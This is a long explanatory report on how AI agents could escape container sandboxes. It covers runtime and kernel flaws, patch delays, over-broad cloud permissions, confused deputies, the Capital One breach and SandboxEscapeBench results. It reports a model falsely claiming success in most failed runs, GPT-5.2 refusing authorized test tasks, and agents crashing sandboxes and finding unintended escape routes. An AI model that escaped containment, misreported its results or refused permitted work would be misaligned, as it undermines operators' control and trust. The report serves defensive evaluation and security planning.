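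One error in runc has come back repeatedly. AppArmor and SELinux depend on a label that runc attaches to each container process. CVE-2019-19921 let an attacker make runc write this label to a dummy file, so the restrictions never applied. The maintainers then made runc check that it was writing to a genuine kernel file. In 2021, while fixing another flaw, developers changed how runc handles paths and accidentally reintroduced the problem. According to Fan and colleagues, this was not disclosed until 2023, as CVE-2023-27561.

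CVE-2025-52881 then let an attacker get around the check itself by redirecting the write to a different kernel file that was genuine but had no effect. In GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Opencontainers/Runc package*, the maintainers describe this flaw as primarily "a more sophisticated version of CVE-2019-19921". Sarai acknowledges that the maintainers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences. Other people reported the flaw before the maintainers had finished a broader fix.

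CVE-2025-52881 also weakens defenses against the other two flaws. Docker's default AppArmor profile would have blocked CVE-2025-31133 by itself, and the default SELinux policy should have stopped CVE-2025-52565, but neither helps if the attacker first uses CVE-2025-52881 to keep the label from applying. AppArmor and runc's covers, nominally separate barriers, both relied on runc writing to the right file. User namespaces, which keep root in the container from being root on the host, remained effective against the other two flaws because they don't depend on the label. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommended running runc itself without root privileges.

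Kernel fixes also sometimes fail. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 fixed kernel bugs that Google's automated testing system had found. At least 4.1% of the fixes corrected another fix in the same collection. The kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and many of its rules about memory and timing exist only as conventions among developers, so a test suite cannot check them. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that developers discover most incomplete security fixes within 50 to 200 days, but one spelling error in a fix went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Neither study could count incomplete fixes that no one had yet recognized.

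### Why the scores understate the risk

Sarai scored the November 2025 flaws for runc alone and warned that they would probably score much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. Because runc is a command-line program on one machine, the score of 7.3 is based on an attacker who already has limited access to that machine and needs another person to take some action, such as starting the malicious container. A hosted service with the same faulty code may accept images from any customer over the internet and start them automatically, so the attacker would need neither prior access nor another person's action.

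CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, notes that an attacker who escapes a container may also reach the program that manages the machine for the cluster. Through that program, the attacker could control every other container on the machine and possibly the rest of the cluster.

The severity scores for kernel flaws have a similar problem. Copy Fail scores 7.8, lower than several flaws that require a malicious image, partly because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That requirement hinders someone attacking a company's web server from outside, but not an AI agent that already runs code there. An operator who sorted repairs by score alone could easily fix a less urgent flaw first.

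### What vulnerability counts can show

Counts of kernel vulnerabilities have risen steeply, but part of the rise comes from a change in how they are counted. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers. It is deliberately overcautious and assigns them very broadly because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when developers fix it. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, a company blog post, gives a total of 4,325 for 2024. An automated tally, *What is the Linux CNA?*, had reached 10,294 by mid-2026, which leaves about 6,000 for 2025 and the first half of 2026.

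Monthly figures also depend on when maintainers process the entries. *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May* (Spengler, 2026) reports 177 entries in March 2026, 378 in April and 892 in May up to the 28th. Three earlier months had higher totals, but only because they included older bugs that the kernel project was adding retrospectively. In July the project published 432 entries in two days. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, explained in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that he had fallen behind on reviewing them after six weeks of conferences and vacations.

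AI-assisted searching accounts for much of the recent increase. The number of CVEs fixed per kernel version averaged about 500 in the 6.x series, then passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and approached 2,000 with version 7.2 (it-daily, *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version*, 2026). A member of the kernel's security list said that it used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Elektrine, *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*). Many are duplicates, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). This suggests that attackers with those tools could find the bugs too, and that a newly found flaw may not stay secret for long.

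The surge in discoveries may reflect a backlog of old bugs rather than a worsening kernel. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN suspected that people now report bugs faster than they write them. The nine-year-old Copy Fail flaw fits this explanation, but it is only one example. If the explanation is right, new reports should eventually fall even if people keep searching just as hard. Kroah-Hartman expected the cleanup to take at least 18 months.

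The counts show that widely used, heavily reviewed code contained thousands of bugs that its developers consider potential security problems. They don't give the probability that a particular sandbox will fail. Most systems use only a small part of the kernel's source code, and Kroah-Hartman estimated that a normal system's administrators need to look at only about 10% of the entries. That would still have been about 430 entries in 2024, more than one a day. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many of those bugs a program could use to escape a well-configured container.

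### The patch gap

A kernel fix goes through several steps before it protects a machine. Developers add it to the main version of Linux, then adapt it for older branches. The adaptation often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026). Companies such as Red Hat and Canonical use these branches to build the versions their customers install. The operator then has to install the update and usually restart the machine. Meanwhile the fix is public, so an attacker can study it to work out the flaw.

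This can affect even a company that updates regularly, as Copy Fail did Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs servers in 330 cities and restarts most of them on a four-week cycle to install new kernels. Arges, Zaman and Islam report in *How Cloudflare responded to the "Copy Fail" Linux vulnerability* that the fix had been in the main version of Linux for a month before the disclosure. Nobody had yet adapted it for the older branch that most of Cloudflare's machines used, so the company's regular updates did not include it.

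Cloudflare's engineers tried to disable the faulty component, but found in a test data center that other software depended on it. They wrote a small program that let only approved software use the component, and had it running across the company's servers a little over a day after the disclosure. Four days later, the company resumed restarting servers with the repaired kernel. The engineers found no sign that anyone had attacked the company, and its monitoring software detected their own test of the attack within minutes. Operators without kernel engineers would probably have had to wait for the official update or disable the component and break the software that used it.

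Older kernels wait longest for repairs, although the age of the branch predicts the delay only weakly. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) gives median times to a repair of about 1,100 days for version 6.12 and 2,700 days for version 5.4. According to the study's title, severity does not matter. These periods must include time before anyone knew of the flaw, since version 6.12 was little more than a year old at the time. They measure how long a flaw exists, which is longer than the patch gap. *Aftershock* (2026) found that most of the delay on Google's Pixel phones came after the repair had reached Android's own version of the kernel. Servers have different update systems, but repairs to them can also be delayed for a long time at the last step.

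Runtimes are easier to update because a new version of runc does not require a new kernel, but updating still takes time. Shortly after the disclosure of CVE-2024-21626, a security vendor's scans found the vulnerable version in 60% of organizations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This figure counts organizations with at least one vulnerable system and does not measure how many of their systems were vulnerable or for how long. Wiz's *Leaky Vessels* reports that Google's managed Kubernetes service still had no patch five days after the announcement.

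Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* uses broader data, from more than a billion repair records at 10,000 organizations. Organizations repaired 88% of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, and attackers had working exploits for half of the 52 before public disclosure. Qualys sells vulnerability management software, and it chose flaws that attackers were known to have used. The figures therefore do not describe a typical CVE, but they do show that prompt patching cannot protect against every flaw.

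### How often attackers use these flaws

The vulnerability record can make the danger look greater than it is. Many runtime flaws require an untrusted image, unusual mount settings or both. Sarai states that nobody could exploit the November 2025 flaws on a system that runs only trusted images, and CNCF considers the risk much lower where an organization checks its images before use. Some flaws in GitLab's list do not affect Docker because of how it prepares a container. However, the survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) cites a study in which 50 of 88 common container exploits (56.82%) worked on default settings. That study started from attacks already known to work, so the share would probably be lower among all reported flaws.

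Confirmed attacks are also much rarer than CVEs. In April 2024, CISA recorded demonstration code for CVE-2024-21626 but no attacks (reproduced in GCVE, 2024). The University of Wisconsin–Madison classes two of its 13 kernel entries for 2026 as actively exploited. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws includes Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, CVE-2022-0185 and Copy Fail, but an entry doesn't mean that anyone escaped from a container, because attackers can use the same flaws to become root on a server without containers.

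The true number of attacks is higher than the recorded one, but nobody knows by how much. Victims often have no reason to publish what happened, and many lack the detailed logs that let Cloudflare search for earlier attacks. Attackers also return to old flaws. According to GCVE, CISA added CVE-2022-0492 to its catalogue on June 2, 2026, more than four years after Linux developers fixed it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* that attackers were using it against unpatched systems.

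An agent that can build images and start containers can meet the conditions for exploiting the November 2025 runc flaws by itself, but it normally cannot if its operator always starts it in the same checked image with fixed settings. Anthropic's hosted Claude Code sessions let the agent build images and start containers, and an escape from one of those containers would lead only into the session's own virtual machine. On a shared host, an escape could lead to other people's work.

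Controlling container images is less effective against kernel flaws. Kroah-Hartman, quoted in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, called the recent kernel flaws "very minor" because few systems still have untrusted users. But a server that runs several customers' agents in containers on one kernel does have untrusted users, because any of those agents may be executing code that no one has read.

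## Orchestrators and cloud permissions: what studies of deployed systems find

An agent can reach valuable resources without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the runtime if its operator has given its container access to them, for example through a credential, a shared folder or a cloud role meant for another purpose.

### Reach without a broken container

In Kubernetes, a process often gains wider access through the service-account token inside its container. If the account is allowed to create containers anywhere in the cluster, any process that can read the token can request a new container with far more access than its own. An account with administrator rights controls the whole cluster, and OpenAI's agents gained that level of access in one of the 2026 incidents.

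Operators also share host directories with containers, for example to collect logs or save results. This is harmless for many directories, but a container that can write to a directory from which the host runs programs can leave a program there for the host to run.

Management sockets, such as Docker's, are even more dangerous. The maintainers of containerd, which manages containers for Docker and Kubernetes, consider anything an authorized caller does through its socket to be intended behavior, not a vulnerability. They promise only that a container will get no more access than Kubernetes requested for it. If Kubernetes requests too much, containerd is working correctly when it grants the request, so the mistake will never appear in the vulnerability catalogue.

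The fourth route leads out of the machine through the cloud provider's metadata service. Programs on a virtual machine can query this service for information about the machine, and the replies can include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role. This spares developers from storing passwords in their code, but a container on the machine may be able to make the same query and get credentials that nobody meant it to have. Administrators can prevent this by blocking the container's access to the service.

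Reviews of container security cover these routes alongside software flaws. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) describes a classification of attacks on containers and Kubernetes that includes credential access and discovery, neither of which requires an escape through the kernel. *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) reviews exploits, attacks and defenses together. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) warns that mistakes in different layers combine. For example, a vulnerable image may raise a container's privileges while a misconfigured host exposes the network ports an attacker needs. The study also found that research articles often recommend security practices without explaining how to carry them out. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of container escapes, also includes orchestration tasks.

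### The confused deputy

Some programs have more authority than the people who use them, and an attacker can exploit the difference. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for this output, the compiler overwrote it.

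The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Security researchers now use "confused deputy", from the title of Hardy's paper, for any program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. (Linux capabilities, which divide up root's power, work differently.) With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming-language setting and showed that capabilities alone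 do not prevent all of them.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-scanning tools, predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies. A hijacked agent is one, since it uses its owner's permissions for whoever planted the instructions. An agent can also turn other programs into confused deputies, because the proxies, package services and orchestrators around a sandbox usually have more access than the agent and act on its requests.

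### Capital One

The 2019 theft of customer data from the bank Capital One is a well-documented case of an attacker using a web server's misconfiguration to gain cloud access. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, scanned servers that companies rented from AWS, looking for misconfigured web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), one such firewall let outside commands run on a Capital One server. The first command obtained credentials for a role whose name linked it to the firewall. The second used that role to list more than 700 storage folders, and the third copied data from the folders the role had permission to read. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) estimates that the stolen data covered about 100 million people who had applied for credit cards.

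*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, identifies the technique as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. The server was a confused deputy because it was authorized to use the role's credentials and passed them to the attacker.

AWS and its critics disagreed about who was to blame. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes a letter in which AWS's security chief blamed Capital One's firewall settings, made worse by permissions that were "likely broader than intended". Senators Warren and Wyden replied that Google had since 2013, and Microsoft since 2017, built in protection against the kind of request the attacker used, while Amazon had not. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud (OCC,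 2020). Both sides had a point, because either a stricter metadata service or a narrower role could have prevented much of the damage. The narrower role would have helped against more attacks, since it limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials, however they leak.

The bank's logs contained a warning from March 22, when someone used the firewall's role several times to list storage folders through an anonymizing network. The role was not normally used to list folders. Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's email on July 17, almost four months later.

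Other companies had similar weaknesses but lost less. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025) records that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and stole data from at least 30. Thompson could download data only where the credentials allowed it, so narrow permissions may have protected some of the others. The opinion does not establish how many, and some may have had nothing Thompson wanted.

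AWS offers a stricter metadata service, IMDSv2, which requires a program to obtain a session token before it can request credentials. An attacker who can only make a server relay a simple request usually cannot complete this step. Datadog's 2024 *State of Cloud Security* found that 32% of AWS virtual machines enforced IMDSv2, and Datadog reported about half the following year. But an agent that runs its own code on the machine can obtain the token and then request the credentials. To prevent this, an operator has to block the agent's access to the metadata service or give the machine a role with no useful permissions.

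### Flaws in Kubernetes itself

Kubernetes's central server is a deputy by design, because it relays users' requests to the programs that manage individual machines and to other servers. In December 2018 its developers disclosed CVE-2018-1002105, a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8. After certain failed requests, the central server left its connection to the receiving server open. A user could then send further requests over that connection, and the receiving server accepted them as coming from the central server. This could give a user with few permissions control over other people's containers, even if container isolation worked correctly.

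Five flaws that Aqua Security lists as IngressNightmare became public on March 24, 2025. They affect ingress-nginx, a popular add-on that routes outside web traffic to containers in a cluster. The worst, CVE-2025-1974, also scores 9.8. The add-on checks new routing settings before applying them, and an attacker who could reach the checking service over the cluster's internal network could make it run code without a password. By default, the add-on can read secrets, such as passwords and keys, throughout the cluster. Even an agent in a perfectly isolated container could have used this flaw if the operator had let it reach that network. A network rule blocking the agent's traffic to the add-on would have stopped the attack even before the fix was released.

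Flaws of this kind account for a sizable share of recent escapes. NanoVMs' *Last Year in Container Security* counts 16 container escapes from the start of 2025 to early February 2026. Eight came from flaws in container runtimes, and the others came from flaws in software, such as orchestrators, that exposed a runtime to attack. NanoVMs, which sells a competing technology, describes its count as informal, so it may have missed some.

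### How many permissions go unused

Most published measurements of cloud permissions come from companies that sell tools for managing them, and their results have been similar for years. Microsoft (2021) used risk assessments from more than 150 organizations and found that over 90% of identities (people, programs or machines with their own account or role) used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* later found that 1% of granted permissions were in use. It also counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, too many for any administrator to know what they all do or how they interact. It classed over half of them as high-risk.

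Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* attributes unused permissions to ordinary working habits. Developers grant broad permissions during deployment, before anyone knows what a program will need, and rarely cut them back. They copy old roles because writing new ones takes longer. Automated jobs leave accounts behind after the project ends.

Reports from 2026 also find that many permissions are excessive or unused. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) analyzed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found excessive permissions in 99% of them. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which presents the same data, the workers used 4% of those permissions over 90 days, and 31%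 of the workers could change or delete sensitive data. These permissions belong to employees rather than programs, but an agent that works through an employee's account inherits them. The agent might use permissions that the employee may never have had a reason to use, for example by deleting a database to free up disk space.

A low usage rate can still exaggerate the danger. A single wildcard rule can grant hundreds of permissions, so one careless line may account for most of the unused total. Some permissions are for yearly tasks or emergencies and would look unused over 90 days. The 99% figure also does not distinguish an identity that can read one unneeded log from one that can delete every backup.

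Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower measure. In 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services could assume roles with excessive permissions that Tenable rated critical or high. In 53%, accounts outside the organization could assume roles with critical excessive permissions. Tenable, too, sells cloud security products, but its 18% figure is more informative than the 99% figure because most organizations passed. Because it counts organizations rather than Kubernetes clusters, it doesn't show how many clusters run workloads with too much authority.

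Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks specific practices among thousands of its customers, using data mostly from September 2026. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, but it publishes the queries behind many of its figures, so readers can at least see what it counted.

| Practice | Earlier share | 2026 share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS users with access keys more than three years old | 20% (2023) | 30% |
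| Google Cloud service accounts with keys that old | About 17% (2023) | 29% |
| Organizations that run virtual machines in their AWS management account | 9% (2025) | 14% |
| Organizations that limit AWS access to trusted accounts or networks | 40% (2025) | 55% |
| Organizations that use only short-lived credentials when GitHub's automation connects to AWS | 45% (2025) | 54% |

Only the last two rows show improvement. Old keys matter because a stolen long-lived key works from anywhere until somebody revokes it. The management account controls all of an organization's other AWS accounts, so an agent that took over a virtual machine there might be able to reach everything the organization has on AWS. The improvement in the fourth row is patchy because most of these organizations set the limits separately on individual resources. Only 2.3% used the main kind of organization-wide policy for the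 purpose, so a new storage folder may start without any limits.

### Counting machine identities

Administrators can limit programs, scripts and agents separately only if each has its own account, key or token. Palo Alto Networks, which sells identity security, surveyed more than 2,900 security decision-makers for its *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) and reported 109 machine identities for every human one. *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), from CyberArk, another identity security vendor, surveyed 2,600 decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees.

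The 2026 ratio is somewhat doubtful. According to Palo Alto Networks, 79 of the 109 machine identities per employee are AI agents, which would mean nearly 40,000 agents at a company with 500 employees and only 30 other machine identities per employee. If the 2025 total consisted mainly of conventional service accounts and keys, their number per employee must have fallen by more than half in a year, although respondents named machine identities as a leading cause of growth. More likely the categories changed, or many respondents guessed. The survey is probably better evidence of what security staff find difficult. In it, 56% of organizations reported that they could not effectively limit service accounts to the permissions they need. Among executives, 54% believed their organization was completely effective at enforcing least privilege, but 61% of the people who do the work disagreed.

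### Whether an attacker could get there

An excessive permission harms nobody until someone gains control of the identity that holds it. Surveys of settings rarely show whether an outsider could gain that control, because this depends on network rules, application flaws and where the credentials are stored. For example, a role that can delete every database may belong to a machine that nothing outside the company can contact.

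Identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the more than 750 incidents that Palo Alto Networks investigated in 2025, and identity-based methods accounted for 65% of initial access. Datadog cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with a software vulnerability. These findings do not conflict, because they cover different periods and kinds of incident, and together they suggest that permissions and patches both matter. Neither source counts the organizations that had equally poor settings but were not breached, a number needed to calculate how much a given misconfiguration raises the risk.

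An agent can use any role attached to its sandbox from its first command. It is unclear how often such roles are too broad. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports that 57% of organizations run their own AI agents, and that these agents and the servers connecting them to tools often have more permissions than they need. But its summary gives no figure for how often this happens, and Wiz also sells cloud security.

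### Checking policies by machine

Access rules are easier for software to analyze than kernel code because they are short and have a precise meaning. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS policies into mathematical logic and proves statements about them.

Suppose *P* is the policy on a sandbox's role, and *Q* is a limit that the operator wants it to respect, such as "read files in one storage folder and do nothing else". Write *P(r)* if the policy allows a request *r*, and *Q(r)* if the limit does. Zelkova can then ask whether there is any request for which

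*P(r)* and not *Q(r)*

is true. It passes the question to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. If the solver finds such a request, the policy allows something it shouldn't. If the solver proves that there is none, the policy stays within the limit for every possible request. Testing could not achieve this. A policy may depend on the sender's network address, and the older version of internet addressing alone has about 4.3 billion of those.

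The problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, so a solver may fail to answer in reasonable time for some policies. The guarantee also holds only if the logical model matches how AWS enforces its rules. But for the question it addresses, such a proof is much stronger evidence than a manual review of permissions.

Many customers could not have used Zelkova directly, because they would have had to write *Q* in a formal language. Its successor, AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, instead reduces a complicated policy to a short list of statements about who has access to a resource, using a method described in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that the customer then only has to decide which of these statements describe intended access.

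Even "public" needs careful definition. AWS treats a policy as granting public access if it lets in anyone beyond a small set of named accounts, networks or users. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) points out that this definition works badly for network addresses, because a company's office network may contain thousands of them, and counting each as a separate trusted party would make a private policy look public.

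A policy analyzer could have caught only some of the problems at Capital One. It could have reported that the firewall's role could read customer data, and an administrator might then have removed that permission. If Capital One had restricted the role to requests from its own network, the stolen credentials would have been useless from Thompson's computer, and an analyzer could have proved that the restriction had no gaps. It could not have found the firewall's misconfiguration, because that was not part of any access policy. It also cannot detect a confused deputy that makes the harmful request itself from inside the permitted network, because the policy allows that request.

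In *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, Amazon researchers apply similar methods to network connections, using several automated reasoning engines to determine whether one part of a cloud network can reach another. This addresses part of what the surveys leave out, but a network path is only one condition for an attack. An operator could prove that an agent can contact a database only through an approved gateway and still not know whether a bug in the gateway would let the agent read other people's records.

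## Benchmarks that measure whether models can leave a container

An agent can escape through a misconfigured container or an unpatched kernel only if it can find and exploit the weakness. Vulnerability catalogues and cloud surveys don't measure that ability, so researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI published in March 2026, is a detailed example for containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark works and how nine models performed. The researchers later added newer models, one of which solved every task.

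### A container inside a virtual machine

In each task, an agent works at a command line inside a container, which runs inside a virtual machine. The agent has to read a one-line file that the designers placed in the virtual machine, outside the container. If it succeeds, the virtual machine still separates it from the real host. A program checks whether the agent's answer matches the file exactly. A looser check could have inflated the scores, since DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed runs.

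The agent has root privileges inside most of the containers and can reach the host and the internet, although it has no search tool. Its instructions describe the work as authorized security research and state that the goal is to escape, but they don't identify the container's weakness.

Marchand and colleagues based the 18 tasks on three of the five layers in the container security survey by Jarkas and colleagues. Four tasks concern orchestration, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. The benchmark leaves out flaws in individual applications, which reveal little about container isolation, and attacks on hardware, which are hard to standardize. Every task contains a publicly known type of weakness, such as Dirty Pipe or the 2024 flaw in runc. A fixed set of known weaknesses lets researchers compare models, whereas the supply of zero-days is open-ended and keeps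 changing. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Time a professional would need | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Full privileges, access to Docker's control socket, or write access to a host directory |
| 2 | 3 | About 10 to 30 minutes | Excessive Kubernetes permissions, access to the host's processes, or CAP_SYS_ADMIN |
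| 3 | 7 | About 30 minutes to 2 hours | Known flaws in runc and the kernel, or other excessive capabilities |
| 4 | 2 | About 30 minutes to 1 hour | Known flaws in Kubernetes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | The 2022 flaw in CRI-O, or older kernel flaws |

One security expert assigned the ratings, and two others then rated the tasks independently. The three agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But any two of them gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, so neighboring levels are not sharply distinct.

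### The first results

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both always escaped on levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of attempts on level 3, and never succeeded on levels 4 and 5. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

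The paper's full table of results gives other figures for Opus 4.5. It shows 52% overall, probably because it leaves out some runs that errors interrupted, and it also shows two successes on a level 5 task. The later update gives 56%, which matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18).

Results on level 3 varied sharply between tasks, so an operator can't treat the 40% average as the chance that an agent will exploit any particular flaw of this difficulty. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in at least four of five runs on the same three tasks, and failed every completed run on the other four. Five runs are also too few to establish that a model can't do a task. According to the paper's 95% confidence intervals, a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

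Some low scores may reflect a model's unwillingness to do the task. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its runs, far less often than the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped working before it ran out of tokens, and in about 46% of all its runs it wrote something that resembled a refusal, often asking for proof of authorization. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they had no access to the training details. Such reluctance is not a dependable safeguard, because models often refused in one message and then completed the task.

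### How success grows with computing

Averaged over many tasks, the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

*success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)*

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens helped about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Many runs cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

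Individual tasks don't necessarily follow this smooth curve. On one level 3 task, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent needed to do a minimum amount of work. A longer attempt would help on that task, but repeating attempts that are too short would not. On one of the easier tasks, the successful runs varied widely in length, so luck probably played a larger part and repeated attempts may work better.

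If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one escape. A container that held during one short test may therefore fail when an operator runs hundreds of agents in identical containers, or lets one agent work for days. Marchand and colleagues conclude that containment tests must account for token limits, retries and the number of parallel attempts as well as the model.

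### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

To exploit a weakness, an agent has to find it and then make an attack work. Marchand and colleagues separated these steps by giving GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that named the type of weakness or its CVE number. Below 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with the hint, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early in a run.

With larger budgets, the models diverged. Hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Marchand and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it explored without guidance, and that hints narrowed its search too early.

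An operator who runs outdated software therefore can't rely on the agent failing to notice. Many agents in ordinary use can also search the web for known flaws in the kernel they run on. The agents in the benchmark had no search tool, so the results without hints may underestimate what agents with web search can do.

Models also found four unintended routes to the file, which relied on default login details or on kernel flaws other than the planted one. The designers closed these routes only after models had found them. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of testing agents, concludes that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. Otherwise, breaking out of the test may be easier for an agent than finding a subtle flaw in a carefully checked program.

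### Saturation within months

For the newer models, Marchand and colleagues raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 19 of 30 |
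| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 32 |

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Scores on Cybench, an older cybersecurity benchmark, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 somewhat exaggerates the improvement in the models themselves, because Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens. Solving every task at least once is also a lenient standard, since Mythos Preview succeeded in only one of five runs on one level 4 task. Its 84% success rate over all runs is the better figure to compare with Opus 4.5's 49%.

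All four models did better on level 5 than on level 4, so the experts' ratings were a poor guide to how hard the tasks were for these models. Both level 4 tasks involve Kubernetes, while two of the three level 5 tasks attack the kernel. The models may be relatively weak at attacking Kubernetes, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

In the longer runs, agents also sometimes failed in a new way, by breaking the sandbox while attempting an exploit, which left them unable to run more commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures. The median crash came only 11% of the way through a run, so these failures don't show that the model couldn't have escaped. The crashes also make it unclear whether more computing still helps on the hardest tasks, where success rates stopped rising with the token budget.

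Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the agent's access. But a crash could still do damage. In about a quarter of the crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, and a similar crash on a shared server could interrupt the work of everyone whose containers run there.

When the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer show how much better the next model is. According to the research organization Epoch AI, this caused confusion about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Cybersecurity benchmarks close to saturation made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits, but newer ones such as ExploitGym revealed large differences. SandboxEscapeBench still separates the two models in single runs, but leaves little room to measure improvement beyond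 Mythos Preview.

The public tasks remain useful for tracking smaller models as they catch up. An operator who uses a cheap model may benefit from knowing that it rarely gets past level 2, and from knowing when that changes.

### From planted weaknesses to real sandboxes

SandboxEscapeBench measures an agent's skill when a weakness exists. It doesn't measure how many weaknesses a sandbox has or how easily an agent can reach them, as *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative study of isolation software, points out. In simplified form, the chance of an escape through a known weakness is the product of two probabilities:

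*P(escape) = P(usable weakness) × P(agent exploits it, if it is there)*

The designers planted a weakness in every container, so *P(usable weakness)* is 1 by construction. Mythos Preview's chance of exploiting it averages 0.84 per run. An operator running a model this strong therefore can't count much on the agent failing to exploit a weakness, and has to concentrate on removing known ones. The equation leaves out zero-days, which the benchmark doesn't test.

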